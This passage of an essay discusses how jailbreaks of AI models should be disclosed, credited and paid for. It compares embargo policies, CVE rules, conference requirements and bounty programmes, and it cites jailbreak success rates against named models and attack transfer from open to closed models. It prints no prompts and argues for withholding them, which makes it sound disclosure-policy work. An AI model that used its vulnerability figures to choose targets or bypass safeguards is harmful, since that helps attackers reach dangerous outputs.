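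### The case for publishing early

Early publication puts pressure on slow companies. Barton-Cooper privately reported the same jailbreak template to several developers. Some fixed the problem, while others later released flagship models that were still vulnerable. The developers who did nothing faced no public consequences, because nobody outside knew about the report.

SpaceXAI's behaviour complicates this argument. It never properly answered Barton-Cooper's email, and Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025. When Barton-Cooper retested it later, the template worked on only 11% of requests. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without replying, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. The improvement came before the evaluation was public.

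Publication also warns companies that the finder never thought to contact, and it lets other researchers reproduce the result. Reproducibility is a strong reason to publish, since Fang and colleagues rebuilt attacks far more successfully when they had the original code. But a finder can meet much of this need by sharing the prompt with vetted researchers, as Barton-Cooper offers to do with institutes, though this helps a large laboratory more than a student whom nobody has vetted.

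The main argument for restraint is that a jailbreak template leaves an attacker little work. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, describes a contrasting case, Java4Shell, a serious flaw in the software that runs Java programs. The security firm Calif published an explanation of the flaw in November 2026 but withheld its exploits for specific applications. Calif pointed out that each target needs its own setup, so an attacker who read the explanation still had a good deal to do. Barton-Cooper's template worked on many models without any tuning, so publishing it would have left an attacker little to do beyond typing in a request.

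Dangerous outputs are a further reason for restraint. A developer can block a prompt later, but it can't take back accurate instructions from the model once somebody has posted them. Publishing such instructions doesn't seem worth any gain in reproducibility, because a researcher who needs to confirm them can have a specialist read them in private.

The arguments for publishing and for withholding mostly apply to different information. To put pressure on companies, a finder needs to publish the jailbreak's existence, the dates and the results, while most of the danger comes from publishing the method, the prompt and the outputs. A finder who publishes only the first group gets most of the benefit of both approaches, but readers can't check the results independently and have to trust the finder's numbers.

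### Deadlines in software and silence about jailbreaks

| Policy | Time from report to publication | Effect of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | None |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None |
| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in other people's software | 90 days; for reports from January 2027, 30 days if high or critical and 45 otherwise | Allows earlier publication, with a wait before full technical details |
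| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Finder and Anthropic agree it case by case | No rule given |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | No limit | Secrecy continues unless Anthropic consents |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | No end date given | No rule given |

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, announced its new deadlines on 13 November 2026. It used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI models now let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team chose to shorten the main deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. Vendors also feared that some companies would decide the deadline was impossible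 to meet and stop trying.

Anthropic shortened its own deadlines three days later. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: AI can now help write fixes, and Anthropic is seeing more cases of different people finding the same flaw. The company no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for 90 days. It also acknowledged that some of its most serious reports had passed the existing deadline without becoming public, and gave the maintainers involved another 30 days.

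The two policies differ on severity. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the deadline, because it changes how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both positions are defensible for software. For jailbreaks, severity seems more useful for deciding how much to publish than when, since the prompts and outputs of the worst ones should stay private longest.

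Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for a wait of about 30 days between a patch and the publication of full technical details, so that people can install the update. This wait has little purpose for a jailbreak of a model that the developer hosts, because a new classifier protects every user on the day it goes live. The better reason to wait is that the jailbreak may still work on other developers' models.

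Anthropic's software policy does not cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. So a maintainer who receives a serious report from Anthropic in January 2027 will normally have 30 days, or 44 with an extension for good progress. But Anthropic can permanently keep secret a jailbreak reported through its model safety bounty. The danger of the prompts explains part of the difference. But Anthropic's argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks, probably more strongly when they use familiar components. If others are likely to find the same weakness within weeks, permanent secrecy mainly keeps the public from learning about it.

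Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo that gives companies a reasonable time to fix the problem, but they don't say how many days. Mozilla's bounty platform, 0DIN (2026), lists a low-severity jailbreak affecting 12 models from six developers as disclosed on 18 December 2025 and published 204 days later, on 10 July 2026. One of the 12, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has since been retired, so some of the results are already out of date.

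### Setting an embargo when the fix is partial

Finders usually wait to publish until a flaw is fixed, but that sets no publication date for a jailbreak that is never fully fixed. The simplest remedy is to publish something a fixed number of days after the report, whatever the developer has done. Project Zero has now adopted this rule for software. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, especially when the code ran where outsiders could not inspect it. The team will still track fixes and report on them, but whether a flaw is fixed will no longer affect the publication date. The rule suits closed language models well, because outsiders cannot inspect them either.

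A fixed date also makes sense because most of the benefit of waiting comes early. Suppose, to invent an example, that a jailbreak works on 90% of requests when the finder reports it, 10% after a month and 8% after two. The success rate falls by 80 percentage points in the first month but only two in the second, while the risk that somebody else will find the jailbreak continues throughout. A developer that wants an extension should therefore be able to show that its fix is still improving.

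The success rate that remains after a fix matters more for the full prompt than for the other levels. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times will probably get through at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because monitoring may catch someone who repeatedly triggers a classifier. Still, a 99% block rate alone does not make a working prompt safe to publish.

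It would therefore be better to release the levels on different dates than to set one embargo for everything:

1. After 30 to 45 days, the finder announces that the jailbreak exists, when the developer heard about it and how it responded.
2. After about 90 days, the finder adds results by model and the component families, unless naming the families would give away an attack on a model that is otherwise hard to break.
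3. The method follows once the affected developers have tested their fixes against variants as well as the original wording. A developer that refuses to test shouldn't be able to delay this step indefinitely, so a coordinator should be able to set a final date.
4. The full prompt goes only to developers and vetted testers for as long as it works on any widely used model, and the harmful outputs stay private permanently.

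The finder and developer should also agree in advance what happens if the jailbreak leaks. Calif lost control of two embargoes in two months, first with a flaw in PHP and then with Java4Shell. In the second case, Kershaw reports, Calif said on 17 November that it was going public early, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon. An AI developer could similarly prepare by keeping a stricter temporary classifier ready. The classifier might refuse too many harmless requests for everyday use, but that would be tolerable for a few days.

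### Open-weight models

A developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak can still give the developer time to train a safer successor and give companies that host the model time to add their own classifiers.

Barton-Cooper's results show how much those outside safeguards matter. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, fully answered more than 99% of requests placed in the template. Barton-Cooper also tested Muse Spark 1.1, a later Meta model, through the company's own service. With reasoning off, the template had one doubtful success in 179 requests. It had none with reasoning on, because the service returned an empty response to every request. The models differ in other ways, but anyone who runs Llama 4 Maverick at home can leave out any outside filter.

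Publishing a jailbreak that works only on an open-weight model often adds little danger, because an attacker with the weights can also train the refusals away. But newer open models resist jailbreaks better. With reasoning off, the template succeeded on 20% of requests to Kimi K3, compared with 99% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.5. A jailbreak that works on one of these newer models could therefore save an attacker some work.

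The greater concern is that jailbreaks can transfer between models. Zou's group found attack strings on open-weight models that also worked on closed ones, so a finder can't assume a jailbreak is harmless just because the test model was open. Before publishing the prompt, the finder should try it on the main closed models and, if it works on any of them, follow the timetable for closed models.

### What conferences ask of authors

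Academic authors also have to meet the rules of the conference that publishes their paper. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, said in its 2025 call for papers that warning vendors 45 to 90 days before publication was consistent with authors' ethical obligations, and it reserved longer periods for exceptional cases. Authors could submit a paper before warning anyone, but the paper had to describe what they had done or planned to do about the flaws.

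USENIX Security, another leading venue, required authors in 2025 to discuss the ethics of their work and explain how they complied with its open science policy. Under that policy, authors share their code and data by default and must justify any exception. The two requirements can conflict for a jailbreak paper, and the exception allows authors to withhold a working prompt.

The checklist that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required with every 2025 paper had no comparable timetable. In one question, authors had to say whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and they could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The question fits a large collection of jailbreak prompts fairly well, but a single template printed in an appendix could easily fall outside it.

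These rules have a limited effect on timing because many researchers post a preprint months before a conference publishes the paper. Zou's group released its attack strings that way, so no conference's disclosure period delayed them.

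## How finders are credited and paid

People who find jailbreaks can't rely on being credited or paid, whereas those who report software flaws can often expect thanks in the vendor's advisory and sometimes a fee. What jailbreak finders get depends mostly on the subject of the harmful answers the jailbreak produces and on whether they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

### Forms of credit

The most formal credit is being named in an advisory. OpenAI (2025) promises this to people who report security flaws, under a name or an alias, and also lists them on its CVE page if they ask, but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. CERT/CC is more open, and its Inception note credits both people who reported the jailbreaks it describes.

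Companies also thank finders on their own pages. In February 2025, Anthropic named the winners of its public challenge to jailbreak its classifiers, and thanked Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK's AISI for testing prototypes of them. Companies can also credit finders in system cards, as OpenAI did when it attributed several universal jailbreaks to AISI in its card for GPT-5.6. An independent finder has no way to claim a mention in either, because the company decides whom to include.

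Anyone who has published something citable can be cited in a paper, but leaderboards are less accessible. *Vulnerability Credits*, kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, counts the advisories that name each of 27,816 people and organisations, but a jailbreak with no vulnerability record doesn't add to anyone's count.

Finders can name a jailbreak without anyone's permission. Barton-Cooper cited Policy Puppetry by name a year after HiddenLayer announced it, so the name has earned HiddenLayer some lasting credit. Press coverage doesn't require permission either, and it can come before anyone has confirmed the finding. In June 2026, VPN Central named Pliny in its headline, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, while the jailbreak was in dispute.

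### Whether jailbreaks get CVE numbers

Several hundred organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers, usually for flaws in their own products. OpenAI is a CNA, but it does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks. Forkast reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 and can assign numbers for flaws in its own software and services.

The general rules leave more room to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability than OpenAI's policy does. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability and allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak violates a policy, but a CNA could argue that a rule against explaining nerve agents is a content policy, not a security policy. The rules also advise against assigning CVE numbers to attacks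 that only escape detection, unless the product claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Anthropic claims that its classifiers block certain subjects, but it's debatable whether a subject is a "specific pattern".

Other rules favour the finder. A CNA may not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI, and a CNA that can't decide should assign one. If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA declines to number it, a supervising body must decide for itself. A finder who has published a jailbreak could therefore ask for a second opinion.

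NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. NVIDIA says a jailbroken model is only doing what its training led it to do, and the fault lies with the surrounding application for failing to detect or limit the attack. By that reasoning, jailbreaks of Claude or ChatGPT could still get CVE numbers, because both are applications with their own safeguards. NVIDIA's better argument is that a CVE number should help people find and fix a particular weakness, and one assigned just because models can be jailbroken would not.

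Prompt injection flaws do get CVE numbers. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists CVE-2024-3303, a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL lists a 2026 example in Amazon's Kiro Web. The GitLab flaw exposed someone else's data, a clear loss of confidentiality. A jailbreak, by contrast, usually gives the user an answer the developer wanted to withhold, so the harm falls on third parties outside the system.

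Assigning CVE numbers to jailbreaks would also be messy. Under the CVE rules, products that don't share the vulnerable code should normally get separate numbers, so a jailbreak that works on seven products might need seven numbers. A CNA, an organization authorized to assign CVE numbers, may also issue a new number for the vulnerability that remains after an incomplete fix, and most fixes for jailbreaks are incomplete. A separate catalogue, with one entry per technique and a list of affected models, would probably serve finders better than the CVE list.

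### The credit roles, applied to an invented jailbreak

The format of CVE records is still worth borrowing because it separates the kinds of work that go into a finding. In an invented case, Mira, a student, sets an AI model to search for jailbreaks, and it proposes combining three components published by three unrelated groups. Mira confirms that the combination works on many requests. She has no contacts at the developer, so her supervisor, Tomas, reports it. Priya, an engineer at the developer, reproduces it, and CERT/CC warns the other affected companies.

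The definitions below paraphrase those of the CVE Program. The category "other" comes from the machine-readable version, CVE Program's *CVE JSON record format*.

| Role | What the person or thing did | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Identified the flaw | Mira |
| Reporter | Notified the vendor | Tomas |
| Analyst | Checked that the report was accurate, or how severe the flaw was | Priya |
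| Coordinator | Helped organise the response | CERT/CC |
| Remediation developer, reviewer or verifier | Prepared, reviewed or tested the fix | The developer's staff |
| Tool | Helped to discover the flaw | The AI model |
| Sponsor | Supported the work | Whoever paid for Mira's computing |
| Other | Anything else | Perhaps the authors of the components |

A fair credit line might read:

> Mira found this jailbreak with an AI model (name and version), which proposed combining techniques published by Okafor (2023), Lindqvist (2024) and Rao (2025). Mira tested the jailbreak, Tomas reported it, Priya reproduced it and CERT/CC coordinated the response.

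The format handles the second sentence well. It distinguishes finders from reporters, as CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also does, so Tomas doesn't get credit for Mira's discovery. If Mira had also reported the jailbreak, she would need two entries, since each entry has one role. However, the role is optional, and version 5.0 sets "finder" as the default. If a clerk enters Tomas's name without a role, the record may present Tomas as a finder.

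The other two sentences fit the format badly. "Tool" covers both a scanner that Mira ran once and a model that came up with the whole idea, and nothing in the format records the difference. No specific role fits Okafor, Lindqvist and Rao. "Finder" would be false because they didn't find this jailbreak, and "other" conveys almost nothing. The record could link to their papers as references, but the links wouldn't show what each of them contributed. The CNA can't explain this in the record's main description either, because the rules forbid crediting anyone there.

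Even a complete credit can be lost when other databases copy the record. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 46.9% of them. GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux project had none in a combined 1,424 records, while WPScan, which covers WordPress, had them in all 342. Syed then traced 43 credited records into the US National Vulnerability Database, which had dropped every credit because its format has no field for them.

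The Linux developer Greg KH (2026), replying on the same mailing list, concluded that Syed was a bot. That is a reason to check the figures before relying on them, which anyone can do because Syed published the scripts and raw data. If the figures are right, a CVE number for a jailbreak would give its finder much less visible credit than one might expect.

### Findings made largely by AI

The way AI models are credited in 2026 is inconsistent. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, says Naveen Sunkavally discovered CVE-2026-34197, a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ, "with the assistance of Claude". But CIRCL's list of credited names also includes "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)" as separate contributors, with one advisory each.

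Treating the person, rather than the AI, as the finder seems right in most cases, because somebody has to answer the developer's questions, agree to an embargo and take the blame if the report is wrong. Recipients also increasingly insist that a person be involved. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or merely theoretical reports written by AI, and requires a working demonstration with every submission. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in bulk, asks for reproducible evidence, human validation and a check for duplicates, but has no requirements about who should get the credit.

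Crediting only a person can still mislead readers. If Mira's model tried ten thousand combinations overnight and she only read the results in the morning, "found by Mira" suggests a skill she may not have. Naming the tool helps a little, but less each year. Sunkavally always has Claude make the first pass through source code when looking for flaws, and once everyone works that way, readers will learn very little from a note that the finder used AI.

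A description of how much the model did would be more useful. *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), from GCVE, a decentralised alternative to the CVE system, defines four levels of AI involvement (none, assisted, augmented and generated) and three of human review (none, partial and full). These labels apply to writing or analysing a vulnerability record, not to discovering the flaw. If they were extended to discovery, "generated, with full human review" would accurately describe Mira's jailbreak.

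### Borrowed prompts and uncited components

Academic papers depend heavily on prompts that hobbyists wrote. Barton-Cooper cites Shen and colleagues for the DAN family of prompts. The citation correctly credits Shen's group for collecting and analyzing the prompts, but the people who wrote them get nothing from it.

It is hard to credit people who post jailbreaks online. People copied the DAN prompt and changed a few lines, so the person who posted a given version may have written little of it. Some posters have deleted their accounts, and others may not want a research paper to connect them with a jailbreak. Linking to the original post also leads readers to a working prompt. A reasonable compromise is to name the community and the date, include the poster's handle if they agree, and leave out the link.

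Anthropic says one aim of its model safety bounty is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single legitimate channel, but it pays for "novel" ones. "Novel" could mean new to Anthropic or new to the world. If it means new to Anthropic, the company could pay someone who copied a prompt from a stranger's forum post, and the person who wrote it would get no money. Requiring submitters to state where each part came from would at least let the company know this before deciding whether to pay.

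Crediting components can conflict with safety, because naming a component's author discloses the component or at least narrows the search for it. Barton-Cooper dealt with this by citing earlier work for each family while withholding how the template used it. That seems the best available practice, even though it gives the earlier authors vaguer credit than an ordinary paper would. There's no need to divide the credit into percentages, which the ablation results couldn't support anyway.

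### Pseudonyms and company announcements

Finders who use a pseudonym can still be credited publicly. The CVE format accepts any text as a name, and OpenAI accepts aliases for security reports. After its 2025 challenge, Anthropic thanked one winner as Salia Asanova, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* also included her handle, @saltyn. Publishing both the name and the handle is helpful if the finder agrees, because readers can then connect the award to what the finder has posted under that handle.

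Getting paid anonymously is harder. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty have to give their name, affiliation and experience. Someone like Pliny could in principle give the company a real name and stay pseudonymous to everyone else, but people who won't identify themselves even to the company can't collect the bounty.

Security firms have the opposite problem, since their announcements earn them customers as well as credit. That doesn't make the findings false, and a company that lives on its reputation has some reason to be careful. In software, the records offer a partial check. CVE descriptions may not contain advertising, and an outsider can compare a company's publicity with the flaws that actually carry its name. VulnCheck did this in April 2026 for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose publications had no full list of CVE numbers. It found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, of which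 40 credited its researchers or affiliates and 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related products. The count was a lower limit, because many flaws were still unpublished and the wording of credits varied. (VulnCheck's post is itself publicity for a company that sells such data.)

Nobody could do the same for a firm that announces jailbreaks, because no comparable records exist. Readers have to judge each announcement on its evidence. Missing results for older attacks, as with Policy Puppetry, are a better warning sign than a memorable name or a product link.

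### What the bounties pay

Anthropic opened the first large bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. It invited researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet released, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI followed in 2025 with a bounty for ChatGPT agent, and then another on similar terms, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025).

| Date | Programme | Condition | Reward |
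|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, private test of unreleased safeguards | One novel jailbreak that answers a set number of harmful questions | Up to $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public challenge | First to pass all eight levels | $10,000 |
| | | First to pass all eight with a universal jailbreak | $20,000 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5 | First prompt to get answers to all ten questions | $25,000 |
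| | | First team to answer all ten with several prompts | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | First prompt to get answers to all five questions | $25,000 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, model safety bounty | Each novel universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale | Up to $35,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, ongoing biology bounty | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 (or GPT-5.5, until 27 July) | $50,000 |

All of these concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, and the 2024 programme also covered cybersecurity. The pay is poor elsewhere. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme pays nothing. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, but it normally excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI directs people who find them to its private campaigns.

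OpenAI doubled its top reward between April and July 2026, and had already halved the number of questions since 2025. This may mean that the newer models are harder to break, or that too few good testers were applying. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost over $14,000, and its search never found one. A reward of $50,000 might cover a skilled tester's costs, but the tester takes all the risk of finding nothing.

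Under OpenAI's terms up to April 2026, only the first person to find a universal jailbreak could claim the main prize, even if later finders used completely different methods. Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak, so testers have a reason to continue after someone else has found one.

### Who won Anthropic's public challenge

The 2025 challenge is the best documented case of who was paid for what. It ran from 3 to 10 February on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's new classifiers. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic added the prizes on the third day. 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it.

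Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, were the first to pass with a universal jailbreak, which earned the $20,000 prize.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels by any method, which earned the $10,000 prize.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal.
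- Andres Aldana also passed all eight, with methods that Anthropic did not count as universal.

Under the announced rules, Senft-Grupp and Aldana would have received nothing, but Anthropic decided to pay them anyway. The challenge's payouts totaled $55,000, so the two shared $25,000. Anthropic has not said how it divided that sum. Payouts averaged about $15 for each hour participants spent on the challenge, although nearly all of them earned nothing.

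### Where the threshold falls

Anthropic considered Senft-Grupp's entry borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and because Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the answer to get through the last one. Both objections are sensible. A jailbreak that somebody has to rewrite for every question is closer to a set of narrow jailbreaks, and one that needs part of the answer is less useful to an attacker who doesn't know it. But no natural point separates a small adjustment from a new jailbreak, so a judge has to choose one, and in this case $20,000 could have depended on the choice.

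The number of questions matters as much. If a jailbreak has the same independent chance *p* of getting a full answer to each question, its chance of getting full answers to all *n* questions in one pass is *p*^*n*.

| Success rate per question | Chance of clearing five | Chance of clearing ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 75% | 24% | 6% |

FAR.AI's audit counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of requests in one domain. A jailbreak that just meets that threshold would usually fail a bounty that requires answers to all ten questions in a single pass. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because real questions aren't independent and testers can normally try again. Still, the difference in standards means a finder can honestly call a jailbreak universal in a paper and receive nothing for it from a developer.

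In the private round before the public challenge, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, one that got the model to answer all ten questions. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made this the goal, and thought a partial jailbreak, which worked on some of the questions, would also have revealed worrying gaps in the protection. The result was good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but little evidence of how many participants got six or seven answers.

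Willison is right about the information, since an attacker with one purpose may need only one answer. All-or-nothing rules also magnify grading errors. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to assess about 10% of the answers to question 4, and most of the participants affected ran it again. Two people passed question 7 but not question 8, and Anthropic rechecked their submissions by hand or with corrected tools before confirming the result. One grading error could have cost a finder the whole prize, rather than the eighth they would have lost if the money had been split equally across the levels.

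Developers have a reason to keep the threshold high. If they paid well for every partial success, testers would submit many small variations on the same weakness, and someone with a universal jailbreak might sell it to them in pieces. A published pay scale that rises steeply towards the full set of questions would avoid most of this. OpenAI's current terms allow smaller awards for "partial wins", but at the company's discretion, so a tester can't know in advance what five good answers out of ten, or three out of five, would earn. Anthropic's sliding scale is based mainly on how detailed and accurate the answers are, rather than how many questions the jailbreak covers.

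### Payment in exchange for silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to receive both a bounty and public attribution once an embargo ends. Under the biology bounties, finders generally have to give up public attribution to compete for the money. They can't list a confidential finding among their publications or use it to persuade an employer, and if somebody else later publishes the same jailbreak, that person will get the academic credit.

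The arrangement is arguably fair. The companies state their terms before anyone applies, participation is voluntary, and $35,000 or $50,000 is good pay for a few weeks' work and some discretion. Consultants often sell confidential work. Anthropic also lets participants say that it selected them for the programme, which has some value on a CV.

This reply is fairly convincing for winners but much weaker for everyone else, because testers must stay silent once they sign the NDA, while the company decides later whether to pay them. A tester whose jailbreak answers one question too few may get neither money nor credit. Anthropic's terms also don't guarantee that a winner will be mentioned if the company publishes the work.

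Anthropic's record suggests that it could offer finders better terms. In 2025 it paid the challenge winners, named them and described the most successful strategies in general terms, without publishing the prompts. In 2026 it splits the rewards, offering money in the biology bounty and the freedom to publish in the cyber jailbreak programme.

The dangers of biological material justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but hardly justify hiding who found the jailbreak. Developers could let every successful participant publish one standard statement giving their name or alias, the model, the date and confirmation that the company had accepted a universal jailbreak. Attackers would learn only that the safeguards had failed once, and companies already disclose such failures in AISI's tests. The finder would receive public credit as well as money.
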